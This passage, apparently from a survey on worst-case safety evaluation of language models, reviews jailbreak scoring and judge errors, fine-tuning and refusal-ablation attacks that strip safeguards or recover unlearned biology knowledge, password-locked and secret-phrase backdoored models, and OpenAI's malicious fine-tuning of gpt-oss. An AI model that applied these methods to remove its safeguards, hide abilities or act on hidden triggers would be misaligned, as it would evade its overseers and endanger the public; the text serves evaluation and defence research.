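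### Scoring willingness and usefulness together

StrongREJECT grew out of a similar problem. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. They proposed a score that requires a model to be both willing to help and able to:

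$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 or 0. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A willing answer rated 4 for specificity (0.75) and 2 for convincingness (0.25) scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer that says nothing specific or convincing.

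Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. A judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.01 on average, and gave answers that people had rated completely harmless an average score of about 0.04.

A worst-case test depends on how often harmless answers score above the threshold, which the average of 0.04 doesn't show. If every harmless answer scored 0.04, none would cross the threshold, but if 4% scored 1 and the rest 0, nearly every request would appear to produce a harmful answer within 100 tries. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt. This is cautious for a single answer, but it adds false alarms when only the highest of thousands of scores counts.

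### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and Souly and colleagues found that attacks often make a model's answers worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so any change in its score had to reflect ability rather than willingness. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. Few people can grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse mathematics or biology, attacked them and marked the answers. If the original model's accuracy is $A_0$ and the accuracy of the answers obtained by attack is $A_1$, the tax is

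$$\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. Under an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Other attacks caused almost no loss. An attack's success rate did not indicate how much accuracy the model would lose, and larger models did not lose less.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in more capable models. They applied 28 attacks to Claude models on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues, since 19 of the 28 put the request into a cipher, which stronger models decode better. The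 strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a task for agents. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on these losses when they argue that a model is safe.

Fine-tuning seems to avoid most of the loss in accuracy. When Nikolić and colleagues removed the refusals by further training, accuracy stayed close to the original. But they trained on ordinary questions and answers about the refused subject, which may have helped preserve accuracy more than cruder training would.

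Neither group tested plain resampling. The jailbreak tax should be small in that case, because the request is unaltered and the model has no cipher to decode or role to play. But repeated sampling also selects unusual answers, and the October study found incoherent ones among them at an ordinary temperature. The method of Nikolić and colleagues could settle the question by repeatedly sampling a model that refuses mathematics until it answers, then marking what it writes. Even if the tax is zero, someone with 10,000 answers to a dangerous request still has to work out which of the compliant ones are correct, and ASR@N doesn't measure that work.

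### Errors that differ between attacks and models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do not inflate all results equally, so their errors can distort comparisons. People labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the ratings support 22%.) The labellers used a broad definition of harmful, which included partial compliance and did not require the content to be correct.

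The attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request gained the most from false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. This result is less damning than the paper's title suggests, because the test included only answers that one judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. On Mu's broader sets, the best judge agreed with people on 92% and 95% of answers. The harder set is still more relevant to worst-case testing, because flagged answers determine ASR@N.

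In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues used two common judges to score 5.27 million answers from ten attacks and 25 models. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. They also re-examined a published comparison of two models on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge had rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9%, a statistically significant difference. Human reviewers rated them safe on 92% and 90%, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 313 requests.

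Some of the noise arises before any judge scores an answer, so a better judge would not remove it. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable set-ups. Its success rate varied from 71% to 85% depending on details such as conversation formatting and the numerical precision of the weights. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

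### Correcting a reported rate

In their study of sampling and prompt improvement, Beyer and colleagues had people check 400 flagged answers. Where the judge had flagged only one of the sampled answers to a request, that answer was really harmful 54% of the time. If each flagged answer independently has a 54% chance of being harmful, a request with $m$ flagged answers is really broken with probability

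$$1-0.46^m$$

The probability that at least one flagged answer is actually harmful is 54% for one flagged answer, 90% for three and 98% for five. For GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, correcting for false flags lowered the attack success rate (ASR@50) only from 65% to 62%, because most requests counted as successful attacks had several flagged answers.

Assuming that the judge's errors are independent tends to give a high estimate, because a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may misclassify the others for the same reason, such as a fictional setting. If all the flagged answers to a request are right or wrong together, extra ones add no evidence, and the corrected ASR@50 is 54% of 65%, or 35%. Using the larger audit's 22% instead of 54% gives 14%. The reported 65% is therefore compatible with a corrected rate anywhere from 14% to 62%, depending on how often the judge errs and how its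 errors cluster. Counting harmful answers that the judge missed would raise these figures.

(The correction for single answers is inconsistent. People confirmed 59% of the flagged answers produced by greedy decoding, which should lower the reported 32% to 19%, but the paper's table gives 25%.)

### Checks for a worst-case report

Human review can remove most of the uncertainty about false positives, and it takes less reading than the number of samples suggests. One harmful answer is enough for a request to count towards ASR@N, so reviewers can start with the highest-scoring answers and stop at the first one they confirm. Reading ten answers for each of 313 requests means about 3,000 readings, even if the model produced three million answers. For this, testers have to keep several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. Beyer and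 colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. That is enough to expose a badly failing judge, but if half of the 100 prove harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful share still runs from about 40% to 60%. Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise instructions that would not work.

A control set measures false alarms under the conditions of the actual test. The tester draws the same number of answers to requests known to be safe, applies the same judge and keeps the highest score. If a share $F$ of the controls appears broken, the reported rate is $R$ and the judge misses nothing, the corrected rate is

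$$\frac{R-F}{1-F}$$

With $R$ at 65% and $F$ at 10%, this gives 61%. Innocent requests do not work as controls for StrongREJECT because its scoring questions are written for forbidden requests, so a good answer to an innocent one would score close to 1. Its controls have to be harmful requests paired with answers that people have confirmed are harmless, preferably from the same model and attack. The tester should also publish $f$ and the number of answers used to estimate it, so that readers can calculate the expected number of false alarms at any $N$.

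Using several judges helps to find doubtful cases, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. For some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking one judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This reduces random errors, since a judge that errs at random 5% of the time would be wrong three times running only once in 8,000 cases. It doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. It also misses more real harm, because a judge that recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time would do so three times running only 73% of the time.

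Testers also have to set the threshold before they see the results. On the StrongREJECT scale, an answer with middling ratings for both qualities scores exactly 0.5. It counts as harmful if the rule is "at least 0.5", but as harmless if the rule is "above 0.5" or "at least 0.75", the rule used in the 10,000-sample experiment.

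## Fine-tuning as a test of what safety training left in place

Repeated sampling, guided search and prefilling all leave a model's weights unchanged. An evaluator who has the weights can also train the model a little further and see whether the harmful behaviour returns. The reasoning is that a little training can restore an ability the model already has but can hardly teach it a new one. If a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject, or seems ignorant of it, performs well on it again after training on a few dozen examples, its safety training probably suppressed the ability without removing it.

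What counts as a small amount depends on how much training the ability takes to learn from nothing. Let $n_{\text{restore}}$ be the amount of training that brings the safety-trained model up to some score, and $n_{\text{learn}}$ the amount that brings a similar model without the ability up to the same score. If the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{restore}}}{n_{\text{learn}}}$$

is close to 0, the ability was probably suppressed. If it is close to 1, safety training probably removed it. Most studies have measured only the numerator, because the denominator usually requires training another model from scratch without the relevant data.

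If fine-tuning quickly restores a harmful ability, one successful run is enough to show that the ability was within easy reach. A slow return, or none, is weaker evidence because safety training may have removed the ability, or the evaluator may have chosen poor training data or settings.

### The first results

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other requests. The share of answers with the highest harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. They had no access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights and trained it through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for less than $0.20.

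Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, undid the refusals of models from five organisations by fine-tuning them with 100 examples and one hour on a single GPU. They tested for refusals on three kinds of request that the training data did not cover. The examples were single exchanges in English, but the effect carried over to longer conversations and to other languages, including French and Chinese.

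This breadth suggests that the models already had the relevant knowledge, because ten examples can't contain the answers to 330 other requests. The examples can teach a model to comply, but these models already complied with most harmless requests, so they had little to learn.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher than in the first experiment because its standing instructions were different. The researchers suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it.

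### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied the same kind of test to knowledge rather than refusals. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model during unlearning with each method. They also included one model released by another group, for a total of 65.

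Each model underwent five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two of the six disturbed the model's internal activity, and one deleted its least important weights. The other three trained the model further, two on biology papers and one on unrelated encyclopedia text. Every attack had to use the same alteration for all the questions, so it could not force the right answer to each one separately.

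The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 0.25. Since a model can also do badly on these questions because the unlearning damaged it in general, Che and colleagues combined both effects in one unlearning score:

$$\frac{(W_0-W)-(U_0-U)}{W_0-0.25}$$

$W$ is accuracy on the hazardous questions, $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A perfect method scores 1. For representation rerouting, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up, $W$ fell by 0.44 and $U$ by only 0.01. Dividing the difference between these drops by 0.45 gives a score of 0.96, which was the best of the eight methods.

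The table shows the best version of each model for five of the methods.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
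| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

After representation rerouting, the best tampering attack recovered 40 of the 44 percentage points that the model had lost, while the best prompt attack recovered only 2. A tester who used only prompts would therefore conclude that the method had worked almost perfectly. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but this is of little practical value because its model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a test of conversational quality compared with 0.78 for the original.

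According to the paper's main text, all the fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the recovery may have taken more training than the main text suggests. This discrepancy does not affect the most striking result, that a single training step on 64 excerpts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also took much less computation than searching for prompts. The GCG attack took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, while the longest fine-tuning run in the appendix had 50 steps.

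Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth had been further trained to comply with any request. Tampering overcame the refusals of all eight.

To see how much the attacks overlap, they also tabulated how far each of the 11 attacks raised each of the 65 models' scores, giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis, which reduces a table to a few underlying patterns that together reproduce most of it, and found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The first mostly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. Success rates for the prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so a tester who has run four of them would learn little from a fifth and more from one fine-tuning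 run.

The 89% may overstate how similar attacks are in general. All 65 models descend from one original, and 64 of them come from eight training runs. Such closely related models would probably show only a few patterns regardless of how similar the attacks were.

### Whether tampering shows the limit of what prompts can do

Users of a hosted model cannot normally change its weights, but its developer can do so as a stress test. Che and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can give a conservative estimate of what prompt attacks might achieve, including attacks not yet invented.

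There is a sense in which this has to be true. Let $A(\theta, x)$ be the harmful ability that a model with weights $\theta$ shows on prompt $x$, and let $\Theta$ be all the weights an attacker could produce from it, including the unchanged $\theta$. Then

$$\max_{x} A(\theta,x) \;\le\; \max_{\theta'\in\Theta,\;x} A(\theta',x)$$

An attacker who can change both the weights and the prompt can elicit at least as much harmful behaviour as one who can change only the prompt. But a tester never measures the most harmful behaviour the first attacker could elicit. Any finite set of fine-tuning runs finds some value below that maximum, and the value could also be below the maximum for prompting alone. A fine-tuning result is therefore only a lower bound on what tampering can elicit, not an upper bound on what either attacker can elicit.

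Che and colleagues tested whether the success of fine-tuning attacks works in practice as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the co-authors from the institute knew. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The private attack is the fairer test because the other researchers could not have designed their experiments around it. A developer who relied on the fine-tuning result as an upper bound for this attack would have been wrong about five models, or about one in 13.

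The estimate can also be too conservative to help compare models. For seven of the eight unlearning methods, the best tampering brought accuracy to between 0.57 and 0.71, while the best prompt attack reached only 0.27 to 0.39. The model made with gradient difference had the lowest score under prompt attacks but the second-highest under tampering. The tampering ranking would have misled a developer choosing between hosted models.

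Milder tampering was more useful for this purpose. Deleting weights, disturbing internal activity and training on unrelated text all gave results that tended to correlate with the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks, and the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering. But tampering results on WMDP-Bio were little help in predicting how the models would do on a different set of questions, the institute's own biology evaluation, once the researchers had allowed for the general correlation between the two tests.

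### Teaching or revealing

The main objection to this test is that fine-tuning may teach the ability it is supposed to reveal. If an evaluator trains a model on papers about dangerous biology and the model then answers questions on the subject, it may have learned the answers from the papers. The objection is weak for refusals, where the training examples do not contain the answers to the test requests, but much stronger for unlearning.

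One control is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. In the single-step experiment, the 64 excerpts came from biology papers without hazardous content and had at most 512 tokens each, or fewer than 33,000 in total. Another clue is that no form of tampering raised the original model's accuracy from 0.70 to above 0.71. The attacks added almost nothing to a model that still had the knowledge, though a model that really lacked it would have had more to learn.

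A model could still use general biology to work out the answers to some hazardous questions. In 2024, Deeb and Roger ruled out this kind of inference by dividing the supposedly deleted facts into two groups, so that knowing one group does not help in guessing the other. Fine-tuning on the first group recovered most of the model's original accuracy on the second, and that recovery has to come from information still in the weights.

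### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can also check the method by deliberately hiding an ability and testing whether fine-tuning recovers it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains the correct password and a weak model's answers when it does not. In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, so the model could not simply learn to give strong answers whenever the prompt contained extra text.

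An evaluator without the password sees only a weak model. But the researchers know the password and can measure the model's full ability, so they can calculate how much of the hidden part an elicitation method recovers:

$$\frac{A_{\text{elicited}}-A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}}-A_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a locked model solves 20% of problems without the password, 70% with it, and 65% without it after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden ability. In the experiments, a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover all of it. Training on one locked skill could also release others, which the demonstrations could not have taught.

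In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found the model nearly as safe as the original.

Password locks may be easier to break than the suppression that real safety training produces. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built tougher locks with a technique based on circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). Good prompts could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a programming task. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

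These experiments are most useful for interpreting a negative result. If an evaluator's method fails to unlock an ability that is known to be there, its failure to find an ability in another model is little evidence that the ability is absent. Success on password-locked models is less conclusive, because researchers made those locks by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning may be especially good at undoing them.

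### A model that never had the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that most studies lack, between a model trained on all the data and models trained after documents related to dangerous biology had been removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This was 8.42% of the pre-training documents and must have included a lot of harmless text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on hazardous biology.

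The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. This fine-tuning used roughly 9,000 times as much text as the single step that undid most of the unlearning methods in the study by Che and colleagues. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different models, training settings and versions of the test, but a gap that large is hard to explain if fine-tuning mainly teaches models new knowledge.

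In a cleaner comparison within the study, O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model and then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary, harmless encyclopedia text. The circuit-broken model, which had once learned hazardous biology, quickly regained its accuracy on the subject. The filtered models had never learned it, and their accuracy did not change.

A model may do well on multiple-choice questions without having recovered the knowledge they test. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the filtered models' internal activity, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without options. The researchers suspect that the attack led the models to use general tricks for picking the right option. Che and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions, so some of the recovery they measured could have the same source. Testers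 who want to know whether knowledge has returned should also ask questions without options.

### What removal does not prevent

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of a language model and tested the filtered models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

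Filtering training data also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs specific facts to give useful instructions for a weapon, but needs no rare information to write an insult or try to comply with a bad request. If that is right, the distinction between suppression and removal is useful mainly for dangerous knowledge. Developers can hope to keep a model from learning about a subject, but they have no comparable way to make it unable to comply with harmful requests.

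Even for knowledge, the results depend on the subject and the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than filtering out a narrow topic. It also notes that OpenAI's study of malicious fine-tuning found the data filtering for its gpt-oss model ineffective.

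Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the work on filtering, has since become more pessimistic about it. In a LessWrong forum post, O'Brien (2026) calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture". The paper had played down attacks that supply information through a search tool, on the grounds that an attacker who can search does not need the model. O'Brien now thinks this gave too little weight to how useful models would become to people who already have the information, and gives the example of AI agents, which greatly help people who already know how to code.

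### Safeguards that look durable

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but these safeguards have often done far better in the groups' own tests than in other researchers' tests. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often describe resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best of those added after pre-training lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

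*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined two published defences and found that they could fail when someone repeated the original fine-tuning attack with a different random seed or slightly different settings. A defence may therefore be durable only against the exact training run its developers tested.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem by searching for the attacker's best settings. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

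The limit on lost accuracy prevents a misleading result. Without it, the search made Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged would probably be of little help to an attacker. But the check is noisy. It used 560 questions, so an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the permitted loss is only 4.5 points. Because the search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful, it could sometimes select a model that had lost more than 10% of its accuracy but passed by chance.

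All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Post-training made little difference to a model's worst score, which was 0.85 for Qwen3-4B and 0.89 for its base version. The instruction-trained Llama 3 models generally became slightly more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers. Greater size did not protect models either, as Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in smaller tests.

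Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences to three models. Four left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others greatly reduced the Llama models' general ability without preventing the attacks. TAR lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models.

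Testing a defence only against a weak attack can make it look much more effective than it is. In one experiment, researchers tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weakened fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

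Fine-tuning is not always the most revealing test of safeguards designed to resist it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simpler methods, which required no fine-tuning, defeated two of these safeguards.

The number of training steps a safeguard survives is also a poor measure of how much time and money an attacker would need to defeat it. One step on 64 examples processes as much data as eight steps on eight examples each, and the learning rate changes how far each step moves the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training data could be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suggest that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But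 nobody has established how much of that expense an attacker could avoid by using a smaller or cruder dataset.

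## Estimating the worst case before weights are released

If something goes wrong with a hosted model, the developer can add filters or withdraw it. The developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights, so it has to estimate the worst outcome before release. A refusal rate is a poor basis for that estimate. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the rate describes only the released version of a model, which attackers can change.

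The released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this difference across models of very different sizes. They multiply a model's accuracy $a$ on questions about a dangerous subject by the share $c$ of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards:

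$$a_{\text{removed}}\,c_{\text{removed}} - a_{\text{intact}}\,c_{\text{intact}}$$

For biology, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the four-option multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues used, and compliance on 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. They calculated accuracy from the probabilities the model assigned to the four option letters, so a model that would have refused to answer still got a score.

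The tests covered Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. One method of removing safeguards was to fine-tune the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another was refusal ablation, which needs no training and edits the weights to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the gap in scores would be 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. Almost all the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no increase in danger as its models grew.

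The formula probably understates that growth because it counts correct guesses. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing (25%) scores zero, 55% and 85% become 40% and 80%, and the gap then doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. However, Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones in WMDP. Fine-tuning also typically lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while refusal ablation caused almost no loss.

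For a release decision, a model's score after its safeguards are removed matters more than the gap between its scores before and after removal, because a developer could reduce that gap to zero by releasing a model with no safeguards.

### What the attacker can afford

Fifty-one examples are within almost anyone's means. A richer attacker can also teach the model new skills, connect it to tools and sample many answers. Let $b$ stand for the attacker's whole budget of money, data, skill and tools, and let $A(m)$ be the harmful ability of a system $m$. The quantity a developer needs is

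$$W(b) = \max_{m \in M(b)} A(m)$$

where $M(b)$ contains every system that an attacker with budget $b$ could build from the released weights. $W(b)$ can only rise as $b$ grows, so a claim about the worst case means little until the developer has stated $b$.

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

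The price of computing alone can't justify that last assumption. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, this comes to about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker must mainly lack expertise, data and the money for failed experiments.

The attacker is also highly skilled, although OpenAI's main concern in biology is whether a model would enable novices to make known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues argue that the attacker's skill makes their estimate more conservative, since a novice would find it very hard to assemble some of their training data.

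### Removing refusals and adding skill

The malicious fine-tuning had two parts, both based on reinforcement learning. One part, anti-refusal training, rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cruder fine-tuning that Dombrowski and colleagues studied, by contrast, made the model's answers worse.

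The researchers then used domain training to try to raise the model's ability. For biology, they combined public and internal data and trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned. In early tests, it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built extra training data for that skill. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break a deliberately vulnerable program or code to recover a hidden string. The model had a terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

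Comparing the original model, the anti-refusal version and the fully trained version helps separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of added skill. If most of a gain appears after anti-refusal training alone, almost any attacker could get it. A gain that needs domain training is available only to attackers with the data and money for it.

### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main tests, with baselines from people who mostly had doctorates and laboratory experience.

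| Test | Task | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things that practitioners rarely write down | 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published protocol | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below |

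The baselines differ in kind. The 80% is the score of the experts' most common answer. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every tested model beat that. On ProtocolQA, every model also fell short of the median expert's score of 42%.

The most important comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability. To remove the effect of refusals, the researchers used a version of o3 that complied with everything. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. (The model card has o3 ahead on all four, but one point is too little to matter.)

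Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but by a small margin. It was about level with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long answers, it was within the margin of error of both models and of Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss was also clearly ahead of them.

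SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, covering work with pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried biological design tasks and manual probing. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio found across its whole assessment that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

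The researchers also asked the model each tacit-knowledge question many times and took the most common answer, but this did no better than a single answer. Voting helps only on questions where the model picks the right answer more often than any other. If it picks the right option 40% of the time and one particular wrong option 60% of the time, more votes make the wrong result more likely. The human experts did much better together than alone, presumably because they made different mistakes, whereas one model tends to repeat the same ones. This result is consistent with the large effects of repeated sampling on ASR@N, which needs only one success. An attacker who could check answers in a laboratory might still gain from having many answers, and a vote doesn't measure that.

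Another check, on the effect of the pre-training data, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because half of a dataset may still contain most of its facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document their filter caught.

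### Results in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less here. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed 3 percentage points below o3's. The researchers also used five simulated computer networks in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero on all five unless it had hints. (According to the model card, hints did not help either.)

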